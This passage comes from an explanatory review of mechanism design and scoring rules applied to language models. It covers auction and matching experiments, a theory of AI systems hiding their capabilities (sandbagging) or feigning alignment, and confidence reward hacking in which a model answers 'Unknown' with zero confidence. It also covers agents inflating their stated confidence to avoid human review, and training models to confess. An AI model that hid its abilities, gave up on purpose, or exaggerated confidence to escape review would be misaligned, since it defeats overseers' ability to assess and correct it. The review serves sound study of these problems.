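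GPT-4o's and Claude's errors in the sealed auctions were about as large as people's, but most models erred in the opposite direction. About 92 per cent of people's untruthful bids in the first column's auction were too high. Among the models' clearly untruthful bids, 81 per cent of GPT-4o's and all of Gemini's were too low, and only Claude mostly overbid. Kagel and colleagues explain that people overbid because a high bid seems to improve the chance of winning at no cost, but this can't account for most of the models' mistakes.

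Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, give better evidence of where those mistakes come from. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, chosen because they could follow the task but still made errors. Each model wrote a short plan before it bid. The most common plan was to bid slightly below the object's value to keep a profit margin. That makes sense in a first-price auction, where the winner pays her own bid, but not when another bidder's bid sets the price.

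GPT-4o planned its bids in much the same way whatever the payment rule. It said it would bid below value in 66 per cent of its plans for first-price auctions, 68 per cent for second-price auctions and 60 per cent for third-price auctions, in which the winner pays the third-highest bid. In theory, each of three bidders in a third-price auction should bid twice what the object is worth. The people in Cason and Plott's experiment who asked too much for a $2 card made a similar mistake by treating an unusual procedure as an ordinary sale.

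Experience did not correct GPT-4o. When Shah and colleagues included the results of earlier auctions in its prompt, its bids did not meaningfully improve.

Checking only whether the right bidder won an auction can miss such errors. In a smaller experiment, reported in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran a second-price auction 30 times with each of two models. The bidder with the highest value, 90, won every time. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 in all 30 auctions, while Llama 3.1 8B did so only once, with bids that ranged from 75 to 100.

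In Albayaydh and Zhao's example, the rivals value the item at 40 and 65, so if they bid honestly, any bid above 65 wins at the same price. Llama 3.1 8B would then have lost nothing by misreporting, like applicants who omit a scholarship they couldn't have won. The experiment repeats one very simple situation with two models from the same developer. Albayaydh and Zhao also had to rerun Llama 4 Scout's auctions after finding that their program had recorded the wrong number from some of its answers. The result is a useful warning that models can differ sharply under the same rule, but it doesn't reliably estimate how often they misreport.

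### Do the formats that help people also help models?

Models, like people, do better in the ascending auction, which is obviously strategy-proof and so spares bidders from reasoning through hypothetical cases. In sealed auctions for objects worth up to $49, the models Zhu and colleagues tested bid too low on average. In the ascending version, the average gap shrank from $5.30 to $0.30 for Gemma, from $3.30 to $0.50 for GPT-4o, from $1.60 to $1.20 for Gemini and from $0.50 to $0.10 for Claude. The models could not see when their rivals dropped out, so the improvement did not come from extra information.

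The evidence from matching is less clear. Zhu and colleagues had four copies of a model act as students ranking four schools under deferred acceptance. The prompt gave each student's true ranking and, as a possible distraction, a list of the schools that most applicants seemed to favour. On average, the models put 4.2 per cent of pairs of schools in the wrong order. In an obviously strategy-proof version, the models instead had to say whether a particular school was the student's favourite among those left. Claude answered wrongly in 16 of 194 decisions, and the other three models made 3 errors in 577. The first figure counts misordered pairs and the others count wrong decisions, so comparing them doesn't show which version worked better.

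Adding text to the prompt also changed the models' choices, even though the rules stayed the same.

| Added text | Average error in auction bids | School pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.20 | 4.2% |
| The possible outcomes, laid out in order | $1.29 | 1.7% |
| A statement of why honesty is safe | $1.95 | 0.2% |
| A question about what the others will do | $3.93 | 5.1% |
| A question about what the others expect | $3.87 | 9.1% |
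| Advice to think one rejection ahead | not tested | 7.8% |

In the statement about safety, bidders read that their bid decides whether they win, not what they pay, and students read that a rejection only sends their application on to the next school. The questions about other participants worsened the results, probably because they suggested that the best report depends on what others do, which is not true in a strategy-proof mechanism. Asking a model to think harder can therefore backfire if the prompt focuses it on something irrelevant.

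These results are promising but uncertain. Both helpful texts reduced auction errors in all four models, and each effect is statistically significant on its own. But neither effect is significant at the usual 5 per cent level after correction for the 20 prompts that Zhu and colleagues tried.

A description can also help one model and hurt another. Shah and colleagues told models to treat a sealed bid as the price at which they would automatically leave an ascending auction, a description that makes people more truthful. GPT-4o's average error fell from 11.8 to 6.2 per cent. Claude's fell from 8.1 to 7.1 per cent, but fewer of its bids were within 2 per cent of the true value (7 per cent, down from 28). Gemini's error rose from 5.0 to 9.3 per cent. Shah and colleagues point out that Gemini had little room to improve because it was already close to truthful, but that doesn't explain why it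 got worse. A similar description in the other study also hurt Gemini but greatly helped Gemma.

The models' choices and explanations did not improve together. After reading why honesty is safe, the models bid more accurately, but none of the 600 plans they wrote repeated the reason. When Zhu and colleagues asked bidders to consider the worst case for each bid, the share of plans that mentioned it rose from 2 to 43 per cent, but the bids did not clearly improve. The researchers searched the plans for key phrases, which can miss other wordings, and a model's plan may not describe the computation behind its bid. Still, in Gonczarowski and colleagues' experiment, people who could explain why honesty was best were much more likely to be honest. A model's explanation seems to be a poorer guide to its behaviour than a person's, so developers should test models' choices directly.

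### More capable models

The strongest models in these studies have largely mastered the standard second-price auction. Zhu and colleagues also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their average error was three cents, and many of their plans included a short proof that no other bid could do better, which the older models almost never wrote. The helpful texts made no difference because these models already made almost no errors without them.

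Rewording the rules undid much of this. The new version set a "price to win" equal to the highest bid from any other player, and a player who bid more than that would win and pay it. This is still a second-price auction, but Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from $0.12 to $2.24. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were unaffected. Many of Sonnet 5's plans correctly derived the best bid for a first-price auction, which for three bidders is two-thirds of the object's value, but applied it to this second-price auction. Older models had also used a strategy meant for a different auction, though theirs was a rule of thumb rather than a theorem.

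Capability also helped less when bidders were unsure what the object was worth. Shah and colleagues ran auctions in which the object was worth the same to everyone, but each bidder had only a rough estimate of its value. Winning such an auction suggests that the winner's estimate was too high, and a sensible bidder allows for this when bidding. GPT-5-mini was almost perfect when it knew what the object was worth to it, but in these auctions its errors were about 15 per cent under second-price rules and 30 per cent under first-price rules.

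*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in markets with five applicants and five places, with 100 runs of each setting. Every applicant knew everyone's preferences, which makes it easier to find a profitable lie if one exists. The prompts for deferred acceptance used instructions from an experiment on people, so the results can be compared fairly directly in two of the markets. In those two, the models gave truthful rankings 95 per cent of the time and people about 55 per cent.

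The same human experiment included efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, which gives some applicants better places by setting aside priorities that don't benefit their holders. It is not strategy-proof, but people were more truthful under it than under ordinary deferred acceptance, at about 70 per cent. The models' rate under it was 87 per cent, lower than under ordinary deferred acceptance, so their honesty followed the theory more closely than people's did.

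The models often misstated their first choice under the Boston mechanism, where applicants can gain by doing so, and in several cases they ended up with a better match. This suggests that their honesty under deferred acceptance did not come from a general reluctance to misreport. By contrast, most students in Ohio truthfully reported a 60 per cent chance even when the payment rule rewarded them for exaggerating.

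The models did not always behave as theory predicted. Top trading cycles is strategy-proof, but Gemini's truthfulness under it was mostly between 70 and 90 per cent, lower than under the adjusted mechanism. GPT-5.2 misreported more when the prompt described a job market than when it described schools or nurseries, although the rules and preferences were identical.

Hoshino and colleagues noticed that the models sometimes named a mechanism and its best strategy without any hint from the prompt, so they suggest that publishing explanations of a mechanism could make future models more truthful under it. But a model that recognises a famous procedure may choose the wrong strategy when the details change. Testing the models on Guillen and Veszteg's reversed mechanism, which exposed a similar weakness in people, would help show how much they reason from the rules they are given.

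### Modelling an AI system as a strategic agent

In the experiments, the researchers knew what each model was supposed to want because they had written it into the prompt. Bergemann and colleagues ask what a designer can achieve when she knows neither an AI system's goals nor its abilities. In their theory, an AI system has a private type made up of its capability (the actions it can take and the information it has or will receive) and its alignment (its preferences over outcomes). The designer commits in advance to rules that make the system's later rewards or permissions depend on what it reports.

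A report in this sense can be any behaviour that the designer observes before deciding how to use the system, including a test score. Deliberate underperformance, which AI researchers call sandbagging, is therefore a kind of misreport. A system that can break into a computer network can deliberately fail a test of that skill, but a system that can't has no way to pass. In the theory, a system can hide capabilities but can't fake ones it lacks, whereas it can pretend to have any preferences.

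The designer wants the system to report honestly and then obey the instructions based on its report. Bergemann and colleagues prove that she loses nothing by considering only mechanisms that make both optimal for the system. Given any other mechanism, she could ask the system for its type and then recommend what a system of that type would have done under that mechanism. Any lie that would benefit the system under the new rules would already have benefited it under the old ones. The rules must also deter the system from combining lying with disobedience, for example by pretending to be harmless and then using its freedom to do damage.

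Capability is easier to elicit than alignment. Suppose a capable system gains 5 units of value by passing as a weak one, perhaps because it avoids retraining. A reward of 6 units for demonstrating the skill removes the motive to hide it, and a weak system can't collect the reward because it lacks the skill.

Now suppose two systems are equally capable and the designer can't tell them apart. She wants to give broad permissions to the aligned one and restrict the misaligned one. Broad permissions are worth 2 to the aligned system and 10 to the misaligned one, and restricted permissions are worth nothing to either. The misaligned system will admit it is misaligned only if the reward for doing so is at least 10 higher than the reward for claiming to be aligned. But then the aligned system will also claim to be misaligned, since it gains at least 10 and gives up only 2, so no set of rewards makes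 both systems honest.

Bergemann and colleagues' general test detects conflicts of this kind. It covers every loop in which each type could imitate the next and the last could imitate the first. For each loop, the test adds up what each type would lose by taking the next one's treatment, not counting any reward for the report itself. If the total is negative, no such rewards can make every type honest. Here the aligned system would lose 2 and the misaligned one would gain 10, so the total loss is −8. The capable and weak systems form no loop, because only one can imitate the other.

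Their results on sandbagging, in which a system hides its ability, are similarly mixed. The designer tests a system and then decides which actions to allow it. If more capable systems are also better aligned, they can earn more freedom by revealing their ability, and the designer does as well as if she had known everything from the start. If more capable systems are worse aligned, she would like to restrict them, which gives them an incentive to hide what they can do. Testing then gains her nothing, and the best she can do is give all systems the same permissions.

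In theory, the designer can achieve much more with several AI systems, because she can score each system's report by how well it predicts what the others report. If systems of different types hold different beliefs about each other, and rewards cost nothing and have no upper limit, she can bring about any outcome she wants. Bergemann and colleagues present this as a benchmark, not a practical design.

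These results assume that an AI system's choices are consistent enough to describe as the pursuit of a goal. They also assume that the rewards offered carry some weight relative to that goal, which a designer who doesn't know the goal can't take for granted. To respond to an incentive described to it, the system must work out how its report will affect its later treatment and find the best combination of report and action. That is much harder than bidding in a second-price auction, where a change of wording was enough to mislead Claude Sonnet 5. The results for several systems also require each system to have beliefs about the others' beliefs, which Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge current systems may lack. Even if every assumption holds, the theory shows only that honesty is one possible equilibrium, and it doesn't rule out others, such as one in which the systems collude.

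Training could produce the same behaviour in a system that does none of this reasoning, if it tries the profitable misreport often enough for the algorithm to reinforce it. Bergemann and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Singh and others in which models often gamed coding tasks without writing any explicit plan to deceive. The absence of a written plan is therefore weak evidence that a model has not learned to exploit its incentives.

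## Does training with a scoring rule make a model's stated confidence honest?

Developers commonly train models to reason by giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and admitting ignorance earns no more than making a mistake. The reward doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, and models trained this way tend to become overconfident. An obvious remedy is to add a proper scoring rule to the training reward. The model doesn't need to understand an explanation of the incentives, because the reward changes its weights directly.

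### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model to think about a question, answer it and state a confidence q between 0 and 1. The model earned 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer was correct and −q² if it was wrong. This reward is the usual one point for a correct answer minus the quadratic penalty, which machine-learning researchers call the Brier score.

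The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where each answer depends on facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of these paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present and on six unfamiliar sets of questions about trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

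To measure calibration, they grouped answers by stated confidence and compared the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were correct. The average gap is the calibration error.

| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Accuracy on unfamiliar tasks | Calibration error on unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
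| Correctness only | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| Correctness only, with a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 7 points | 53.9% | 24 points |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

The combined reward almost eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions, with little loss of accuracy. Training on mathematics problems gave a similar result, with the error falling from 26 points to 10 and accuracy almost unchanged. On unfamiliar tasks, the combined reward left an error of 21 points, which is roughly half what correctness-only training produced but still large. A user who asks such a model a new kind of question can't assume its stated confidence is accurate.

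Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from having the model analyse its uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues asked the correctness-trained model to do this analysis before stating a confidence, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 37 points to 34. The model trained with the combined reward had an error of 9 points even when told to skip the analysis. The method also worked on two other small models, although for one, Qwen3-8B, the error fell only from 36 points to 23.

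Good calibration is weaker evidence of honesty than it may seem. A model that gets 62 per cent of questions right could state 62 per cent confidence every time and have no calibration error, but users couldn't tell which answers to trust. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, point out that ordinary calibration tests can't detect this kind of pooling.

The model that Damani and colleagues trained did vary its confidence from question to question. It gave a randomly chosen correct answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent, the chance level, after correctness-only training. On HotpotQA, the average quadratic penalty was 0.37 after correctness-only training and 0.21 for their model. Always stating 62 per cent confidence would have given 0.24, so most of the improvement could have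 come from learning how often the model is right overall, and a smaller part from learning which answers are doubtful.

The model's stated confidences were also sometimes inconsistent with each other. The researchers sampled several different answers to the same question. Only one could be right, so its confidences in them should have added up to no more than 100 per cent. The total was close to 100 per cent on HotpotQA but often exceeded it on unfamiliar questions.

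### When a deliberately wrong answer pays more

The combined reward gives the model two things to choose, an answer and a confidence, and a badly balanced formula can make it profitable to spoil the answer. Suppose the quadratic penalty has weight k. A model whose best answer has a chance c of being right, and which says so, earns 1 − k(1 − c)² if it is right and −kc² if it is wrong. On average it earns

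c − kc(1 − c) = c(1 − k + kc).

A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero earns exactly zero, because the model has correctly predicted its own failure.

When the weight k is 1, as in the reward that Damani and colleagues used, an honest attempt earns c² on average, where c is the model's chance of being right. This is positive whenever the model has any chance, so it always does better to try. When k is 2, an honest attempt earns c(2c − 1) on average, which is negative when c is below one half. With a 40 per cent chance of being right, for example, the average is −0.08, so the model does better to answer wrongly on purpose and score zero. For any k above 1, a deliberately wrong answer scores better than an honest attempt when c is below 1 − 1/k.

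If the reward gives no point for correctness, an honest attempt earns −c(1 − c), so the model does best by failing on purpose unless it is certain of being right. Pęski and Stewart's quiz-taker, who picks a wrong answer in order to predict the failure perfectly, faces the same incentive.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this behaviour confidence reward hacking. The scoring rule is still proper, because for any given answer the model does best by stating the true chance that the answer is right. The problem arises because the model also chooses which answer to give.

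The strategy requires a reply that is sure to be marked wrong. On a yes-or-no question, the less likely answer still has a 1 − c chance of being right, and honestly attempting the more likely answer earns 2c − 1 more on average, for any value of k. But a model that writes free text can usually reply "Unknown", which the checker marks as wrong.

Tan and colleagues trained an even smaller model, Qwen 2.5 (3B) Instruct, with several reward formulas on several question sets. The table shows accuracy after training. "Modified HotpotQA" is their own version of the task with missing paragraphs.

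| Reward | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 32.3% | 41.9% |
| Correctness minus quadratic penalty, k = 1 | 63.2% | 20.3% | 31.2% | 39.8% |
| Correctness minus quadratic penalty, k = 2 | 53.0% | 9.6% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 2.0% | 27.5% | 0.0% |
| Quadratic penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
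| Logarithmic score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Some of the results closely match the algebra. Without a reward for correctness, the model almost entirely stopped giving correct answers. With k = 2, it lost more than half its accuracy on the hard modified HotpotQA questions but only about a sixth on the easy ones, as one would expect if it gave up mainly on questions it was likely to get wrong. Near the end of training, some of its replies were "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. With k = 1, accuracy stayed close to the level reached by training on correctness alone.

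The incentive to give up did not always make the model do so. On hard BigMath problems, the model was right only about a third of the time, so with k = 2 it should often have gained by giving up, yet its accuracy barely fell. On the similar DeepMath collection, the same reward wiped out its accuracy. Tan and colleagues leave the question of when hacking emerges to future work. A developer who sees no harm from a faulty formula on one set of questions therefore can't assume it is safe on another.

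This may also explain an apparent disagreement about the logarithmic score. Damani and colleagues combined it with a reward for correctness and found hacking in a simple guessing game, where the model almost always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence. But they found none on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5 per cent with the logarithmic score and 62.1 per cent with the quadratic penalty. Their HotpotQA test supplied every necessary paragraph, so they could have missed a model that gave up mainly when a paragraph was absent. They also used a larger model than Tan and colleagues.

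Calibration scores can't reveal the problem, because a model that always fails and always predicts failure is perfectly calibrated. In the guessing game, the hacked model had a calibration error of zero and an accuracy of zero. Developers also need to check accuracy, preferably with hard questions measured separately, because average accuracy can stay high even when a model has stopped attempting the hard ones.

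### Which reward formulas are safe?

Tan and colleagues call a reward formula non-hackable if it has three properties. First, as the stated confidence c rises, the reward for a correct answer, f(c), must rise and the reward for a wrong answer, g(c), must fall. Second, a model must earn the most on average by stating its true chance of being correct. Third, a model that does this must earn more on average when that chance is higher.

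The last property, that more accurate answers always earn a higher average reward, holds if being right earns more than being wrong at every level of confidence. When an honest model's chance of being right rises by a tiny amount, its average reward changes by f(c) − g(c) times that amount. Adjusting its confidence slightly makes no difference, because that confidence was already the best one. The gap between the two rewards is narrowest at a confidence of zero, so a designer needs to check only that point. With the quadratic penalty, a correct answer given with zero confidence earns 1 − k and a wrong one earns 0, so the formula passes when k is at most 1.

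The logarithmic score fails this test at any weight, because it puts no limit on the penalty for a correct answer given with near-zero confidence. In the version in the table, giving up has a higher expected score whenever the chance of success is below about 65 per cent. A small enough weight limits the problem to very low chances of success. Tan and colleagues used a weight of about 0.19, at which giving up scores better only when the chance is below about 1 in 75, and accuracy stayed close to that of a model trained only on correctness.

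Another solution is to apply the confidence reward only to what the model writes about its confidence, and not to its answer. Damani and colleagues did this with the quadratic penalty, using a model they had already trained for correctness. Accuracy stayed at 62.0 per cent, whereas applying the same penalty to the whole text reduced it to zero. Calibration error with the restricted penalty was 8 points, somewhat worse than the 3 points from training for correctness and calibration together.

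A non-hackable formula may still reward a model little for improving on hard questions. When k = 1, raising the chance of success from 10 to 20 per cent increases the average reward by 0.03, compared with 0.10 under correctness-only training. Tan and colleagues also tested a hybrid of the quadratic and logarithmic rules, which increases it by only about 0.016. The hybrid passes their test, but accuracy on hard DeepMath problems was 29.2 per cent with it, compared with 41.9 per cent under correctness-only training. Weak incentives at low chances of success may explain the difference, though the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

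The choice of scoring rule also affects whether a model errs toward overconfidence or underconfidence. Under every strictly proper rule, a model gets its best expected score by reporting its exact chance of success, but some rules penalize overconfidence more than equally large underconfidence, and others do the reverse. In theory, this difference shouldn't matter to a model that reports its exact chance. But training stops short of that ideal, and Tan and colleagues found that models tended to err in the direction their rule penalized less. A developer who considers overconfidence more dangerous can therefore choose a proper rule that penalizes it more.

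### Penalising wrong answers but not abstentions

A model that says "Unknown" when it has a 40 per cent chance of being right isn't necessarily behaving badly. For a question about a drug dose, many users would prefer that reply to a guess. But setting k = 2 is a problem because the developer unintentionally trains the model to give up when its chance of being right is below 50 per cent, and does so with a rule that rewards any wrong answer as much as an honest refusal.

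In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) propose choosing the threshold openly. Most popular tests of language models give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a model that guesses outscores an equally knowledgeable one that abstains. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters of them wrong. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so the tests can encourage guessing even if nobody uses them as a training reward.

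Under the proposed scoring, a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. An answer with a chance p of being right scores p − (1 − p)L on average, which is better than abstaining only if p exceeds L/(1 + L). That threshold is 50 per cent for a penalty of 1, 75 per cent for a penalty of 3 and 90 per cent for a penalty of 9. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring in each question, because the right amount of caution depends on the purpose. A wrong guess about what an acronym stands for does less harm than a wrong guess about how many people a lift can carry.

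Kalai and colleagues tried this on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more often when the stated threshold was higher, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, so each would have done better by never answering. The experiment did not train the models, so it measures how well they could already apply a stated rule to their own uncertainty.

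The researchers also tested a precaution in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, this reduced errors but also accuracy, so a developer who wanted a high score would reject it. Once the questions stated the penalty, the precaution improved every model's score at every penalty above zero. When the penalty was zero, a version that picked the better of the two answers also helped.

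A model's choice to answer or abstain shows only whether its confidence is above or below a single threshold. Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, which sets the threshold at 50 per cent. When they later asked it for exact confidences, its calibration error was 31 percentage points, not much better than the 37 after training that rewarded only correctness.

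Many thresholds together do produce a full confidence report. Imagine a series of quizzes, each with its own threshold t and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. Treat a stated confidence of c as a decision to answer in every quiz with a threshold below c and abstain in the others. If a quiz with threshold t has weight 2(1 − t), a correct answer earns

∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) dt = 2c − c² = 1 − (1 − c)²

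and a wrong one loses

∫₀ᶜ 2t dt = c².

Damani and colleagues used exactly this reward. Intuitively, it is safe because an honest model answers only in quizzes where answering raises its expected score, so its expected score is never lower than if it gave up. Tan and colleagues prove that every non-hackable formula is a weighted combination of such quizzes, apart from constant rewards that favour correct answers or treat correct and incorrect answers equally.

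### Training algorithms that distort a proper rule

Even a sound scoring rule can produce dishonest reports if the training algorithm alters the rewards before using them. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, has the model respond to the same prompt several times. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The division is meant to put rewards from different prompts on a similar scale.

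Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found that this division makes a model severely overconfident when it predicts random events. They rewarded predictions with the logarithmic score, which is strictly proper. In a simulation with 20 kinds of event, each with its own probability, a simple model trained with GRPO predicted 99 per cent, the highest value allowed, for every event that was more likely than not, and 1 per cent, the lowest, for the others. Its average calibration error was 24 points, compared with less than 1 point without the division.

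The same thing happened when Qwen3-4B was trained to predict whether disrupting one gene would strongly affect a group of others, using results from real experiments on cells. GRPO gave a calibration error of 29 points. The error was at most 4 points with GRPO without the division, and with two other common algorithms. All the methods were about equally good at identifying which outcome was more likely, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed the poor calibration.

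To see what goes wrong, suppose an event has an 80 per cent chance of happening, and the model predicts 75 per cent in one response and 85 per cent in another. If the event happens, the higher prediction scores 0.06 above the group average. If it doesn't, it scores 0.26 below. The small gain is four times as likely as the large loss, so they almost cancel out on average, as they should when both predictions are equally far from the true probability.

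The two scores are close together when the event happens and far apart when it doesn't. Dividing by the standard deviation stretches the small gap and shrinks the large one until they are the same size. The higher report then counts as 1 above average when the event happens, which is 80 per cent of the time, and 1 below average when it doesn't, for an average advantage of 0.6. The algorithm therefore reinforces the higher report, and the same argument applies at 90 or 95 per cent. In effect, the division rewards a report for how often it beats the others, regardless of the margin, so the most extreme report on the likelier side wins.

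Developers can't find this problem by examining the scoring rule, but it is easy to fix once they know about it. Removing the division restored calibration, and both Damani and colleagues and Tan and colleagues left it out of their own training.

### Errors in the correctness check

A model trained with a scoring rule scores best by stating the probability that the checker will accept its answer. A checker that rejects some correct answers because of unusual wording therefore teaches the model to understate its confidence. If the checker instead accepts every correct answer and three in ten wrong ones, a model that is right 60 per cent of the time scores best by overstating its confidence at 72 per cent. Developers who measure calibration with the same checker will not detect either error.

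Training also rewards the model for giving whichever answer the checker is most likely to accept, so a predictable error by the checker can change the model's answers as well as its stated confidence.

The experiments above limited this problem by using questions with short, definite answers. Damani and colleagues counted a HotpotQA answer as correct only if it matched the reference text exactly. They found that errors in checking mathematics could make training unstable, so they kept only problems with numerical answers. For several of the unfamiliar tasks, they used another small language model to compare each answer with the reference, so the reported calibration errors depend partly on how accurately that model did this. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes in checking answers may distort the confidence a model learns to state.

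### When high confidence earns autonomy

The discussion so far assumes that stated confidence affects only the model's score, but in practice people want these reports so that they can act on them. A company might let a coding agent make a change without review if it reports at least 90 per cent confidence, and send the change to a human reviewer otherwise. If training also rewards the agent for completing tasks without review, its stated confidence affects its reward both through the scoring rule and by determining whether the change is reviewed.

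Lovén and colleagues work out when the agent should exaggerate. Let p be its real chance of success, r the approval threshold, w the weight on the quadratic penalty and A the value of approval to the agent. An honest report below the threshold earns nothing from approval. Raising the report just to r gains A and costs an average of w(r − p)² in calibration, so exaggeration pays when

A > w(r − p)².

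Suppose the threshold is 90 per cent, the real chance is 70 per cent and w = 1. Claiming 90 per cent adds only 0.04 to the agent's expected calibration penalty, so the agent gains by doing so if approval is worth more than 0.04. At a real chance of 85 per cent, the added penalty falls to 0.0025. Because the quadratic rule barely punishes small misreports, agents that narrowly miss the threshold have the strongest incentive to misreport.

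The trilemma in the paper's title is that an agent can't always choose the most useful action, report its confidence accurately and act without review if some useful actions have a true chance of success below the threshold. This is true almost by definition, since an honest report of 70 per cent doesn't meet a 90 per cent requirement. The condition for exaggeration is more informative, because a developer can use it to work out how much weight on calibration would remove the motive to exaggerate in a given case.

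Whether training leads a model to exaggerate its confidence depends on the approval rule. If the chance of approval rises smoothly with stated confidence, even a slight exaggeration raises the average reward, so training that increases this reward in small steps will move the model away from the truth. If approval has a sharp threshold, a slight exaggeration that falls short of it is only penalized. A model that starts out honest and varies its reports very little could then stay honest, but training can find the gain from exaggerating if the model occasionally reports confidence above the threshold.

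The paper's experiment doesn't show how often this happens in training. Lovén and colleagues had Qwen-2.5-7B generate several responses to each of 100 tasks, then selected the one with the highest combined score for calibration and approval. They calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities of the words it wrote, not from a number it stated. As predicted, selection favoured inflated confidence on tasks below the threshold, and the same pattern appeared in two other model families. But the researchers used the formula only to select responses, not to train a model, so the result is weaker evidence than exaggeration in a trained model would be.

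Detecting a small exaggeration also takes many observations. The number needed is proportional to the inverse square of the exaggeration, so detecting confidence inflated by 10 percentage points takes on the order of 100 comparable outcomes, and detecting 5 points takes about four times as many.

Lovén and colleagues suggest two approaches, both of which take some autonomy away from the agent. One is to have one model choose the action and another, rewarded only for accuracy, report the chance that the action will succeed. Exaggerating then doesn't increase the second model's reward, but that model needs as much information about the action as the first, and its mistakes near the threshold will let some risky actions through. The other approach is to decide in advance which tasks the agent must hand over to a competent person or system, and enforce that rule.

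### Predictions that change their own outcome

A report can also affect whether it turns out to be true, though the classical theory assumes it cannot. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that John McCarthy made this assumption explicit in a 1956 paper. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, showed that without it, a strictly proper rule can reward a forecaster for manipulating the world.

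Suppose a bank has a 10 per cent chance of a run if a widely read forecast puts the risk at zero, and each extra percentage point in the forecast adds half a point to the real risk. The only accurate forecast is 20 per cent, because it makes the real risk 10 + 10 = 20 per cent. Its expected loss under the quadratic rule is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A forecast of zero lowers the real risk to 10 per cent and the expected loss to 0.10. The forecaster therefore scores better on average by reporting no risk while believing the risk is 10 per cent, because the outcome is easier to predict when a run is less likely.

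In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove that for every strictly proper rule, not just the quadratic one, there are situations in which exactly one forecast would be accurate but another scores better. If the forecast's influence varies smoothly and in no specially arranged way, the best-scoring report is almost never accurate, except possibly at the ends of the scale.

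The size of the error depends on how much the forecast influences the outcome. In simulations with five possible outcomes and randomly chosen influence, the distance between the best-scoring report and the real probabilities averaged 0.10. For events with two outcomes and a known limit on the forecast's influence, a designer can choose a rule that makes the error as small as she likes. But such a rule must penalize the same misreport vastly more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained on it might learn to predict well only where the penalties are large. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

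Changing the training procedure works better than changing the rule. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest holding the outcome probabilities fixed while the algorithm searches for a better report, then updating those probabilities and repeating. In the bank example, a forecast of zero leads to a real risk of 10 per cent, so the next forecast is 10 per cent. That raises the risk to 15 per cent, and the forecasts keep rising towards 20 per cent. The model isn't rewarded for making the world easier to predict, so it has no incentive to forecast zero.

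An accurate forecast can still do harm. In another bank example from the same paper, forecasts of a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of a run would each be accurate if a newspaper published them. Repeatedly updating the forecast leads to 10 per cent if it starts below 60 and to 90 per cent if it starts above. Both results are honest forecasts, but publishing the 90 per cent one helps to cause the run.

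## Can honest reports be trained when nobody knows the true answer?

A scoring rule needs a record of what turned out to be true, and for many reports nobody has one. A developer who asks a model whether it followed every instruction in a long coding task may have no quick way to check. One approach is to have a judge reward the model for honestly describing what it did. Another, peer prediction, scores each report by how well it helps predict what other participants report.

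### A separate reward for confessing

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the first approach. A confession is a separate report in which a model says whether it followed its instructions. The training has three steps.

1. The model answers a request and earns a reward that depends on the answer's correctness, helpfulness, style and so on.
2. A further message asks for a confession. The model lists everything the answer should have done, including what the user only implied. It then says whether the answer did each of these things and mentions any doubts or difficult decisions.
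3. A judge, which is another language model, scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. This score never raises or lowers the reward for the answer.

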